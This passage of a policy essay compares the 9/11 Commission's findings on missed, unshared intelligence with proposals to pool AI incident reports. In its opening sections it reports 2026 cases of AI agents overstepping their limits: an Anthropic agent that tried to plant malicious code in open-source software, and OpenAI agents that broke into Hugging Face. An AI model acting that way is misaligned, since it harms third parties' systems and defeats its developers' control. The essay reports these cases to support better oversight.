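# The 9/11 Commission's findings on unshared warnings, and whether they apply to AI incident reporting

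## The Commission, the agencies and the comparison with AI

The 9/11 Commission, formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 hijackers seized four airliners and killed 2,977 people. Its final report, published in July 2004, is best remembered for finding that US government agencies each held some of the evidence about the plot but had not combined it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from two leading companies took actions that their makers had not intended. Several former officials then applied the Commission's finding to AI, arguing that the companies building the most capable systems and the agencies that watch for threats should combine what they know before a disaster happens.

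Congress and President George W. Bush created the 9/11 Commission by law in November 2002 to give a full account of the attacks, including how well the country had prepared and how it responded on the day, and to recommend ways to guard against another. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey, was the chair, and Lee Hamilton, a former congressman, was the vice chair. The five Republicans and five Democrats on the Commission presented their report without dissent, and much of what they recommended became law. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) traces two large institutions to the report: the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, and the National Counterterrorism Center. That record and the members' unanimity probably explain why people still cite the Commission in arguments about warnings.

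### The agencies in 2001

Most of the story concerns three agencies. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses intelligence of every kind. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts and analyses signals, chiefly foreign communications. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigates federal crimes and looks for spies and terrorists inside the United States. According to *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission's chapter on reorganising the government, the CIA plainly led the effort against al Qaeda before the attacks, while the FBI "played a very secondary role". The head of the CIA, then George Tenet, was also supposed to manage the other intelligence agencies and advise the president, which the Commission thought was too many jobs for one person.

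Intelligence work and law enforcement have different aims. An intelligence officer wants to know what a foreign group is planning and may watch a suspect for years to find out. The officer writes secret reports for policymakers, and keeping a source alive or a wiretap running can matter more than any one report. A criminal investigator wants to prove that a particular person broke the law, and needs evidence that a prosecutor can show in open court, where the defence may ask where it came from. If an intercepted phone call names a traveller, the intelligence officer has reason to hide it, while the investigator has reason to use it. US law also sets different conditions for surveillance in the two kinds of work, partly to stop the government from using the looser intelligence rules to build ordinary criminal cases. The FBI did both kinds of work, so the separation applied within the Bureau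 as well as between it and the CIA. Officials called the rules, court orders and habits that kept the two apart "the wall".

A stovepipe is an arrangement in which information moves up and down inside one organisation but not across to others. Agencies had reasons for working this way. During the Cold War, each could concentrate on its own speciality, collect its own information and pass it on in formal, finished reports. This worked well enough for counting Soviet tanks and missiles, which did not change much from week to week. Stovepipes also followed from how the government divides responsibility. The CIA's director commands officers overseas, the Justice Department decides whether to seek an arrest warrant, and each wants its own intelligence staff to support those decisions. The Commission conceded that many agencies were "legally and politically entitled to have cast-iron pipes of their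 own".

The Commission proposed what it called joint action, in which agencies define a problem and plan the response together from the start. It distinguished this from cooperation, in which one agency defines the problem and asks the others for help. The Commission gave the example of a suspected terrorist whom the NSA finds travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. Sharing the NSA's report would be only the first step. Specialists from several agencies, working in one centre, would try to establish who the traveller was and where the trip might lead. They would then give the CIA the work overseas, the Department of Homeland Security the border crossings and the FBI its own share, and the centre would be responsible for the progress of the whole case.

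### Who does what in AI

Private organizations are the first to hold much of the evidence about AI. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are the members of the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Evaluators are outside organizations, private or public, that test a developer's models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The US government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, CNAS, a Washington think tank, urged policymakers to expand the government's capacity to evaluate risks through CAISI (CNAS, 2026).

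Regulators enforce the laws that apply to developers, among them the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act. The security agencies include the CIA, NSA and FBI again. They also include a newer body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps the owners of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure to defend themselves. (It appears here as "the agency CISA", because a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information has the same initials.)

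An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit set for it, or in which someone uses it to cause harm. By this definition, an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has caused an incident even if it does no lasting damage. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, such as a safety filter failing for a week without anyone exploiting the gap. The legal categories are narrower. The three American states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the EU requires reports of "serious incidents", but an event can alarm an engineer without falling into either category.

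The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title, which it says people use interchangeably. Information sharing is a continuing exchange in several directions, in which a company might tell rivals, researchers or a government about a new way of tricking a model and learn from them in turn. Incident reporting runs one way, from a company to an authority, after a particular event and usually because a law requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing and limit mandatory reports to a well-defined set of events, because it worries that too many minor reports could obscure the serious ones. That worry is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members, which are the companies that would have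 to file the reports.

Pooling means bringing evidence held by different organizations to one place where analysts study it together. A regulator could receive reports from all six companies and file each one correctly, but it would not be pooling them unless it also compared them.

### How the comparison runs

Jen Easterly made the main public statement of the comparison in an op-ed that *The New York Times* published in late August 2026. The Oman Observer reprinted it as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Easterly led the agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, and Axios also identifies her as a former NSA deputy for counterterrorism.

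Easterly starts from the premise that the signs of a coming disaster are usually visible, but institutions lack the means to combine them into a case strong enough to prompt action. In 2001 the signs included an FBI memo about flight schools, the arrival of two known al Qaeda operatives in the United States, and a series of classified reports about an imminent plot. In 2026 they include an Anthropic agent that tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and a group of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event did consequential harm, and Easterly thinks people will dismiss them for that reason. Institutions discount such evidence because acting on it early looks expensive or alarmist. But a preventable disaster has to be prevented before the evidence is complete, and one can accept this without thinking catastrophe is likely. Easterly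 therefore wants company and government experts to meet weekly in a council that would put the signals together, and says this would need no new agency or statute.

The op-ed relies heavily on two phrases whose meanings have changed from the original. Tenet told the Commission that "the system was blinking red" in the spring and summer of 2001, when the intelligence agencies received a stream of warnings that al Qaeda planned something very large. He was describing an abundance of warnings that had reached the top of the CIA, not facts that agencies had kept from one another. The meaning of "failure of imagination" has changed more. The Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management and called imagination the most important, by which it meant that leaders did not understand how grave the threat was. Easterly uses the phrase for the failure to assemble the signs.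 A weekly exchange of facts helps an official who never receives them more than one who has them and underrates them.

Ben Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who was the Biden White House's special adviser on AI, according to Defense One (2026), testified to the House Intelligence Committee for its anniversary review of the Commission's work. Buchanan said the government of 2001 could neither take seriously a threat that fitted none of its categories nor connect information "scattered across institutional seams". Buchanan added that AI differs from the 2001 case because the most important data about it come from private companies. The Committee quoted the passage with approval on 31 August.

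A third former official, Philip Bobbitt, who directed strategic planning at President Clinton's National Security Council, made a similar comparison in *The New York Times* on 10 September. Bobbitt expects two kinds of attack, an AI-designed cyberattack on infrastructure and an AI-designed pathogen, and says the country is again failing to take preventive steps. His complaint is mostly that a known danger is being neglected, and it would apply even if no agency or company had information it hadn't shared.

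Philip Zelikow was the Commission's executive director, and Hamilton and Kean acknowledged his advice in *Reflections on the Tenth Anniversary of The 9/11 Commission Report*. He has also written on AI. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) called for an intelligence and defence agenda that went far beyond checking the safety of companies' products. The Hoover Institution, which published the essay, lists among its main points a public-private partnership and an independent government capacity to judge the dangers of powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These proposals overlap with Easterly's, but they concern defence capacity and do not depend on any particular interpretation of what happened in 2001.

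Lawson (2026) opposes the comparison in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, replying to Easterly, Buchanan and Bobbitt that officials before 2001 suffered from too much imagination. Lawson argues that they spent the late 1990s picturing cyberattacks and biological terrorism, the same two dangers Bobbitt now attaches to AI, and had so many threats in mind that they did not know which to focus on. Part of the evidence comes from Lawson's 1999 internship at a research centre that studied chemical and biological weapons, and one centre's concerns are weak evidence of what distracted a government. But the objection identifies a problem for any plan to assemble signals, because the same signals may support many frightening interpretations and somebody has to choose among them.

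### The four premises

None of these authors sets the argument out step by step. In its full popular form, the argument is that the government should remove the obstacles to sharing so that someone can put the evidence together and stop the disaster. This rests on four premises, each consisting of a claim about 2001 and a matching claim about AI.

| Premise | In 2001 | In AI now |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal | Several agencies each held part of the evidence about the plot | Developers, evaluators, regulators and security agencies each hold part of the evidence about a coming danger |
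| Barrier | Law stopped the agencies from sharing it | Law stops these bodies from sharing it |
| Inference | The parts together would have revealed the attack | The parts together would reveal the danger |
| Action | Someone would then have acted in time | Someone would then act in time |

Buchanan, Bobbitt and Easterly emphasize different rows. Buchanan's testimony is largely about dispersal, and Bobbitt's article is about action. Easterly relies on inference and action and hardly at all on a legal barrier, as the remark about needing no new statute shows. Support for the legal barrier has to come from other sources, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which says that unclear law and the fear of penalties or lawsuits discourage companies from sharing. Kean combined the last two premises when he said, in a remark the House Intelligence Committee quotes, that most of the commissioners believed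 better communication between the FBI, the CIA and the other intelligence agencies would have stopped the attack. The Commission's own report is more cautious. It says that the plotters were flexible and resourceful, and that "we cannot know" whether any step or series of steps would have defeated them.

All four premises have to hold. If dispersal is false and a single company already has everything that matters about its own model, pooling would add little, and the useful remedy would be to make that company examine its own records more closely or disclose them. If the barrier is false, pooling might still be worth having, but changing the law would not produce it, because the bodies concerned are already free to share and have some other reason for not doing so. They would need a duty, an incentive or a person whose job it is to share. If inference fails, the pooled reports do not indicate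 any particular danger, and what is missing is better tests or better analysts. Finally, a correct warning changes nothing if it reaches nobody with the authority and the will to act on it. Easterly's own example of the space shuttle *Challenger* is close to this last case. Engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could damage the seals in the booster rockets, and the launch went ahead.

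Each premise also has to be true of both the agencies in 2001 and AI companies today. If the law did not forbid the CIA and FBI to share their information, the attacks are not evidence about legal barriers, however strictly the law restricts AI companies. Even if it did, that would not show that an AI lab is barred from warning a competitor about a dangerous model, because different laws apply.

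## What the Commission found about the missed warnings of 2001

Between 1999 and September 2001, American officials had four leads that might have taken them to the plot or to people close to it. *The System Was Blinking Red*, the 9/11 Commission report's chapter on the summer before the attacks, gives the fullest account of them. Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two al Qaeda members whom the CIA had followed in Asia, moved to California and later helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon. An FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo about extremists in flight schools. The FBI's Minneapolis office investigated a flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui. The CIA received scattered reports about a man called "Mukhtar", who turned out to be Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the chief planner of the attacks.

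Two other inquiries covered much of the same material. The Joint Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* came from a 2002 investigation by the House and Senate intelligence committees. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General published *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, which covers only the FBI, in 2005 and released a fuller version in 2006.

| Date | Who held it | Evidence | What became of it |
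|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1999 | NSA | Hazmi's full name, in communications involving a suspected terrorist facility | The NSA judged it too minor to report |
| 5 January 2000 | CIA | Mihdhar's US visa | The CIA did not watchlist him, and the FBI had no record of hearing about the visa |
| 5 March 2000 | CIA | Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles | Officers opened the cable and did nothing |
| Summer 2000 | FBI, San Diego | An informant's mention of two young Saudis, Nawaf and Khalid | The FBI agent did not press for surnames |
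| January 2001 | CIA | A source's identification of a senior al Qaeda figure at a meeting with Mihdhar | It stayed in CIA cables that FBI investigators could not see |
| 10 July 2001 | FBI, Phoenix | A theory that Bin Ladin was sending students to flight schools | Headquarters forwarded the memo to one field office |
| August 2001 | FBI, Minneapolis | An agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking | Headquarters left it out of its message to other agencies |
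| April to August 2001 | CIA | Separate reports on "Mukhtar" and on Mohammed | Nobody connected them |

### Mihdhar and Hazmi

In late 1999 the NSA picked up communications about three men it knew as Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, and officials suspected they might belong to "an operational cadre". The NSA already had Nawaf's surname in its database from earlier that year, but it waited for other agencies to ask before researching anyone's identity, and none asked. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a request would have produced the name Nawaf al Hazmi from the database, and State Department records would have shown that he had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar's.

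The CIA watched the men when they met other al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. The Joint Inquiry's *CIA/FBI Failures in Regard to Two of the September 11 Hijackers*, a chart based on one by Senator Carl Levin, states that by 5 January the CIA had details of Mihdhar's passport, which held a multiple-entry US visa. The CIA told the FBI about the meeting, but the agencies disagreed about whether it had also passed on the visa details. A CIA cable stated that the FBI had received them, but the FBI could find no record of this, and the Joint Inquiry thought the evidence favoured the FBI. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General established that an FBI employee on loan to the CIA had at least drafted a report to pass the details on. VOA's *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks*, a news story on that review, reports that a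 CIA supervisor stopped an agent from sending the FBI information about one of the hijackers.

On 8 January the men flew to Bangkok. The alert reached officials there too late, and the men disappeared into the city. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit nevertheless told his superiors on 12 January, and again on 14 January, that tracking was continuing. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January. In March a cable from Bangkok reported that Hazmi had flown there. According to Levin's chart, CIA headquarters failed to read the cable, but the 9/11 Commission later found that several people in the Bin Ladin unit had opened it. The officer who had handled the case was by then working on other things.

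The two men settled in San Diego, where they lodged with an FBI informant. The informant mentioned them to his FBI handler but gave only their first names, and the handler saw no reason to be interested. The handler later testified that he would have used every available investigative method if he had known what the CIA knew. The Joint Inquiry called what this would have achieved speculative, but thought the informant's contact with the men was perhaps the best chance anyone had to unravel the plot.

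In January 2001 the CIA received information that made Mihdhar look more dangerous. A source shared by the CIA and the FBI said he was 90 per cent certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* three months earlier. The source spoke almost no English, the FBI agent present did not understand his languages, and the CIA officer, a friend of the agent, usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in its internal operational cables, but the FBI agent received only the reports that the CIA distributed to other agencies. Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that the FBI had had access to the identification from the beginning. The 9/11 Commission, which had documents that the drafters of his testimony had not seen, concluded that the FBI had not had this access.

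In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables because he was worried about the rising number of threats. He found Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, and he concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he did not discuss with his FBI counterpart whether the men might be in the United States.

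His review led indirectly to a meeting in New York on 11 June, where an FBI analyst, "Jane", showed three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs to agents investigating the *Cole* bombing. The agents asked why the men had been photographed and put under surveillance. Jane had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, which the agents would have recognized from their work on the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa. She did not share the reports because they carried caveats, markings that barred their release to criminal investigators without permission from a Justice Department office. A CIA analyst at the meeting, "Dave", knew about the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and Khallad. He volunteered nothing, and said afterwards that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. He also told the Joint Inquiry that the Los Angeles trip "did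 not mean anything to him". Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar, who had left the country in 2000, obtained a new US visa. He flew to New York on 4 July.

The search began because John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. She started on 24 July, found the cable about Hazmi's flight on 21 August and understood at once what it meant. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. It had no record of Hazmi leaving, and Mary and Jane assumed that he had left with Mihdhar in June 2000. Immigration files would have shown that they were wrong, since Hazmi applied to extend his stay on 12 July 2000, according to Levin's chart. Both names went on the State Department's watchlist on 24 August.

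On 28 August, Jane asked the FBI's New York office to find Mihdhar. She wanted the office to start as soon as possible, but she marked the request "Routine", which gave it 30 days. One of the *Cole* agents asked to join the search. Jane refused because of the wall, but she had misread the rules, which allowed it. The office gave the job to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York databases and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and on 11 September he asked the Los Angeles office for help. Nobody had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about Mihdhar, though on 21 August it had issued a directive ordering airlines to search nine other named suspects.

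Some FBI witnesses said that agents who found Mihdhar could only have followed him onto the plane. The 9/11 Commission disagreed, arguing that the FBI could have held both men for immigration violations or as material witnesses in the *Cole* case, and that their detention alone might have derailed the plot. But the Commission also thought that finding them in the time left would have taken luck as well as skill.

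### The Phoenix memo

On 10 July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Bin Ladin might be trying to send students to American civil aviation schools. He had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending such schools in Arizona. He asked headquarters to list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek authority to obtain visa data on applicants.

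The agent addressed the memo to six people at headquarters and two in New York, but only three of the eight remembered reading it before the attacks. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI's computer system notified people of a document addressed to them only if the sender had also assigned them a task, and that searching for one's own name was so cumbersome that employees seldom did it. Headquarters sent the memo to the Portland office, mainly because Portland might have been investigating someone named in it. The New York readers thought the memo was speculative. The agent told the Joint Inquiry that he knew it would go to "the bottom of the pile" because headquarters was short of staff and had immediate threats to deal with.

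The memo, now the best-known missed clue, did not predict suicide hijackings. Its author worried that someone might put explosives on an aircraft. The 9/11 Commission concluded that even prompt action on all four recommendations would not have uncovered the plot, though the memo might have made the FBI take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. However, the FBI discovered after the attacks that a flight instructor named in the memo had been an associate of Hani Hanjour, one of the hijackers. Following up the names might therefore have produced a useful lead, even though pursuing the theory about flight schools would not have.

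### Moussaoui

An employee of a Minnesota flight school called the FBI on 15 August about a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Moussaoui had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain, and he became agitated when agents asked about his religion and his travels near Afghanistan. Immigration officers arrested him on 16 August for overstaying his permitted time in the country, which ended his training.

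The Minneapolis agents wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop. They doubted that prosecutors would find grounds for a criminal warrant, so they sought one under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which set up a special court for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents. This meant they had to tie him to a foreign power, a term that covers terrorist groups. French officials linked him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters decided this was not enough. A Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, and an agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen.

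Agencies shared information about Moussaoui more widely than information in the other three cases. CIA officers briefed Tenet on 23 August under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he saw no connection to al Qaeda and regarded the case as an FBI matter. The CIA also sent a cable to its stations abroad describing Moussaoui as a "suspect airline suicide attacker". On 4 September the FBI sent a summary to the CIA, the FAA, the Secret Service and three other agencies. The summary left out the Minneapolis agent's belief that Moussaoui planned a hijacking, and the FAA seems to have done nothing in response. The FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, did not hear about Moussaoui's arrest until 11 September.

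The FBI lacked two facts that would have settled the argument over the warrant. Its London office asked British officials for help on 21 August, but they did not treat the request as a priority. On 13 September they reported that Moussaoui had attended an al Qaeda camp in Afghanistan. Ahmed Ressam, a convicted terrorist already cooperating with American investigators, could have identified Moussaoui from the camps, but the FBI learned this only after the attacks. According to his indictment, Moussaoui's belongings included letters signed by the owner of the apartment where the Kuala Lumpur meeting had taken place. A search would have linked two of the four cases if an investigator had recognized the signature.

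The Joint Inquiry found that the FBI's Radical Fundamentalist Unit handled both the Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui investigation. The unit's chief acknowledged that nobody at headquarters had connected the two, so handling both in one office did not ensure that anyone would link them.

### "Mukhtar" and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed

In the "Mukhtar" case, the CIA itself held all the information it needed to identify Mukhtar as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. In April 2001 it began analysing information about someone called Mukhtar, who was associated with a senior al Qaeda figure and was evidently planning attacks. According to a CIA report of 12 June, a man named Khaled was recruiting people to go to the United States, meet colleagues already there and carry out terrorist acts for Bin Ladin. CIA headquarters presumed that Khaled was Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, and in July the report's source picked out Mohammed's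 photograph. On 28 August the Bin Ladin unit learned from a cable that Mohammed's nickname was Mukhtar, but nobody connected this to the spring reports about Mukhtar.

One reason was that a US grand jury had indicted Mohammed in 1996 over an earlier plot against airliners, so responsibility for him had passed to a CIA branch that located fugitives and did not analyse what they were doing. CIA officers were also sceptical of the June report because it stated that Mohammed himself had been travelling to the United States, as recently as May, and they doubted that "the real" Mohammed would do that. Neither the CIA nor the FBI ever confirmed those trips. The officers' doubt was understandable, but it helped to turn attention away from the claim about recruits.

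Making the connection would not have exposed the whole plot. Mohammed had been in contact with a telephone used by Ramzi Binalshibh, who had sent Moussaoui money, but investigators discovered this only after the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought that following the trail earlier would have required substantial help from the German government.

### The ten opportunities

The 9/11 Commission listed ten "operational opportunities" that the CIA and FBI had missed, in date order and without classifying them. The table sorts them by what failed, and treats the first failure the Commission mentions in each as the main one. Watchlisting counts as passing information on because it means giving a name to consular and border officials.

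| Opportunity | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. January 2000: the CIA does not watchlist Mihdhar or tell the FBI about his visa | Passing on | None |
| 2. January 2000: the CIA makes no plan for tracking Mihdhar and his companions across borders | Planning and acting | Passing on: the alert reached Bangkok late |
| 3. March 2000: the CIA does not watchlist Hazmi or tell the FBI about his visa and flight | Passing on | Seeing what it meant: officers missed the importance of the name |
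| 4. January 2001: the CIA does not tell the FBI that Khallad was in Kuala Lumpur | Passing on | Seeing what it meant: the officer may not have understood the identification |
| 5. May 2001: a CIA official does not tell the FBI what he found in the old cables | Passing on | Seeing what it meant: he was thinking about Malaysia |
| 6. June 2001: officials do not give the *Cole* agents everything relevant in New York | Passing on | Seeing what it meant: the flight meant nothing to the CIA analyst |
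| 7. August 2001: the FBI does not recognize the importance of Mihdhar and Hazmi's possible arrival | Seeing what it meant | Passing on; planning and acting |
| 8. August 2001: FBI headquarters does not recognize the importance of Moussaoui's training and beliefs | Seeing what it meant | Passing on; planning and acting |
| 9. August 2001: the CIA does not connect Mohammed with "Mukhtar" | Seeing what it meant | None |
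| 10. August 2001: the CIA and FBI do not connect Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with the general threat reports | Seeing what it meant | Passing on: the agents on each case knew little of the others |

Failure to pass information on appears in nine of the ten cases, which explains why the popular version of the findings concentrates on it. But it is the only problem in just the first case, Mihdhar's visa. In most of the others, someone who had the information did not see why it mattered and so had no reason to send it to anyone. The August search (number 7) could also be classed as a failure of planning and acting, because Mary understood why what she had found mattered, but the FBI then gave the search to one inexperienced agent with a month to do it. A legal restriction, real or supposed, got in the way in only three cases: the New York meeting, the August search and the Moussaoui case.

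Eight of the ten missed opportunities on the list involve Mihdhar and Hazmi, according to Landers's *Report lists missed chances to derail plot*, a newspaper story from the day after the Commission reported. These eight are mostly repeated chances to correct one mistake, so the list contains fewer than ten separate failures. It is also incomplete, because it omits the San Diego informant.

### The diagnosis

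The 9/11 Commission wrote in chapter 11 of its report that information was not shared, "sometimes inadvertently or because of legal misunderstandings". It did not blame the law itself in that passage. It added that agencies had not pooled their analysis or launched effective operations, and it treated all these failures as symptoms of a government that had not adapted its management to new problems. It compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs for the same patient, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team.

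The Commission asked who had been responsible for the Kuala Lumpur case. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, replied that everyone involved was responsible, above all the officers in the field. The head of the al Qaeda unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct what should be done. CIA managers therefore did not notice that the case had lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it.

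In chapter 13, the 9/11 Commission wrote more explicitly that labels such as "watchlisting", "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" describe "the symptoms, not the disease". In each of its examples, nobody was firmly in charge of the case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign work across agencies, track progress and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. Its main remedy was therefore a counterterrorism centre that would plan operations as well as analyse intelligence. On this view, the missing plan of January 2000, the only item listed in the table mainly under planning and acting, best shows what went wrong in the other nine.

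Later in the same chapter, however, the Commission called "human or systemic resistance to sharing information" the biggest impediment to analysis that draws on every source. Sometimes nobody asked for the information, sometimes it went through a restricted channel, and sometimes a person asked for it but could not have it. Officials could be punished for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. The text therefore supports the popular version of the findings. This statement is compatible with the earlier one, because it concerns analysis and the earlier one concerns the running of a whole case, but quoting only the remark about sharing leaves out what the Commission considered the underlying fault.

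On 5 July 2001 the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, met officials from the FBI, the FAA, the immigration service and other domestic agencies so that the CIA could brief them on the summer's threat reports. The officials understood that they could tell their superiors but could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could circulate but never got one. The briefing dealt mostly with threats overseas, and nobody asked the agencies what they planned to do. US foreign intelligence agencies were watching for attacks abroad, while domestic agencies were waiting for signs of terrorist cells already inside the country. According to the 9/11 Commission, no one was looking for foreigners who would come to attack targets in the United States.

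The other inquiries emphasized different failures. The Joint Inquiry comes closest to the popular version because it mainly faulted the agencies for not appreciating the "collective significance" of their information. Yet it found nothing in their files that would have given specific advance warning of the attacks. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found more ordinary causes. FBI staff on loan to the CIA had no defined duties, and CIA employees wrongly believed that at least one of them was there to make sure information reached the FBI. In the FBI's New York office, a squad of as many as 25 people shared one secure telephone. The Inspector General counted at least five occasions on which the FBI could have learned about Mihdhar and Hazmi, and named the wall as one of several causes.

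None of the three claimed that better handling would have stopped the attacks. The 9/11 Commission thought watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would probably not have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al Qaeda had already adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Letting them in and following them might have revealed more, but the FBI might have lost them. The Commission was more hopeful about publicity, and thought news of Moussaoui's arrest and of a possible hijacking threat might have derailed the plot.

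### The weeks before the millennium

Information moved freely once, in December 1999 and early January 2000. The FBI, which at other times shared almost nothing, passed on a great deal about terrorism. Local police departments and airport managers received intelligence of a kind they had not seen before, and senior officials and congressional leaders paid close attention to the threat. The wall was already in place then, and the same agencies held the information.

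The 9/11 Commission gave two main explanations for why the country was more alert to terrorism in late 1999 than in the summer of 2001. The first was that people were already nervous that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000. The second was news of actual plots. Jordan arrested 16 al Qaeda terrorists who were planning bombings, and an American customs agent caught Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. Ressam's arrest dominated television news for a week, and worried citizens swamped FBI offices with calls. The Commission thought this shared information mattered at least as much as the fear about computers, because everyone now knew that a terrorist had been caught in the United States. In the summer of 2001 the secret reports were just as alarming, but newspapers and television reported very little about a new threat, and FBI field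 offices apparently saw nothing unusual.

The episode is good evidence that the rules in force did not by themselves stop the agencies from sharing information. It is weaker evidence that the rules did no harm, since general warnings and news of arrests are easier to share than the intercepted communications that Jane withheld in New York. The Kuala Lumpur case began during the same alert, when information flowed freely, and it still failed. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that CIA officers told FBI employees about Mihdhar in the Bureau's operations centre at around that time, but nobody recorded the briefings where other FBI staff could find them. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit acknowledged that his overworked staff may have let up once the alert had passed.

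## What the law forbade and what officials believed it forbade

The barrier premise, applied to 2001, is that the law stopped the agencies from sharing what they knew. John Ashcroft, the Attorney General at the time of the attacks, told the 9/11 Commission roughly this in April 2004. Four months later Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the Commission's staff, compared his account with the rules in force and concluded that no law had kept the crucial evidence from the investigators who needed it. Ashcroft and Grewe disagreed about "the wall", the name officials used for several restrictions that came from different authorities and covered different information. Much of the trouble in 2001 came from confusing these restrictions.

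### How the wall grew

J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI until his death in 1972, had the Bureau spy on political figures he wanted to discredit, including Martin Luther King Jr., and it used unlawful wiretaps. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), the share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the FBI fell from 84 to 37 per cent after congressional committees and journalists exposed this. At the time, an attorney general could approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents without asking a judge. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978 as a compromise. A special court would have to approve surveillance, but the government would only have to show that the target was probably a foreign power or an agent of one, not that someone was probably committing a particular crime, as an ordinary criminal wiretap requires.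 A senior official, usually the FBI's director, also had to certify that "the purpose" of the surveillance was to obtain foreign intelligence.

Those words did not bar prosecutors from being involved. The idea that prosecutors had to stay out came from *United States v. Truong*, a 1980 appeal over a warrantless wiretap that predated FISA. The judges held that the government could do without a warrant only while it was acting "primarily" for foreign intelligence reasons. They also agreed with the trial judge that this had stopped once the Justice Department's Criminal Division took a central role. Other courts applied this "primary purpose" test to FISA wiretaps, and the Justice Department adopted it too during the 1980s.

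If a wiretap failed the test, the FISA court could end the surveillance and a trial judge could exclude everything it had produced. Because nobody can observe a purpose directly, lawyers used information sharing as a proxy for it, as Sales explained in *Share and Share Alike* (2010). The more intelligence agents talked to prosecutors, the more a wiretap looked like a way to avoid the rules for criminal investigations.

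These contacts stayed informal until 1994, when the government prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, for espionage. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors many times during the investigation. This alarmed the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (OIPR), which took the Justice Department's FISA applications to court, because a judge might have ruled that the FBI had misused its warrants. Ames pleaded guilty, but OIPR's acting head, Richard Scruggs, began on his own authority to control what the FBI could tell prosecutors. In June he also proposed a "Chinese wall" between intelligence and criminal staff. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004) identifies this as the first known proposal to separate agents inside the FBI.

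The Justice Department issued two documents the following year. One was a March 1995 memorandum, signed by Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick, that covered two New York investigations connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Prosecutors there already had a criminal case when they asked for FISA surveillance to investigate a possible plot to kill people involved in that case. OIPR thought this was the worst kind of application to bring to the court, because the criminal case had come first, so Scruggs and the prosecutors negotiated the memorandum to reassure the judges. It kept the agents on the two investigations apart and acknowledged that its rules "go beyond what is legally required". Grewe reads it as generous to the New York prosecutors, who gained access to the intelligence from the surveillance and later asked to keep the arrangement. The passages that Sales quotes are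 stricter, and withhold intelligence from prosecutors and criminal agents except in special circumstances. Either way, the memorandum applied only to those two cases, and both had ended by the summer of 2001.

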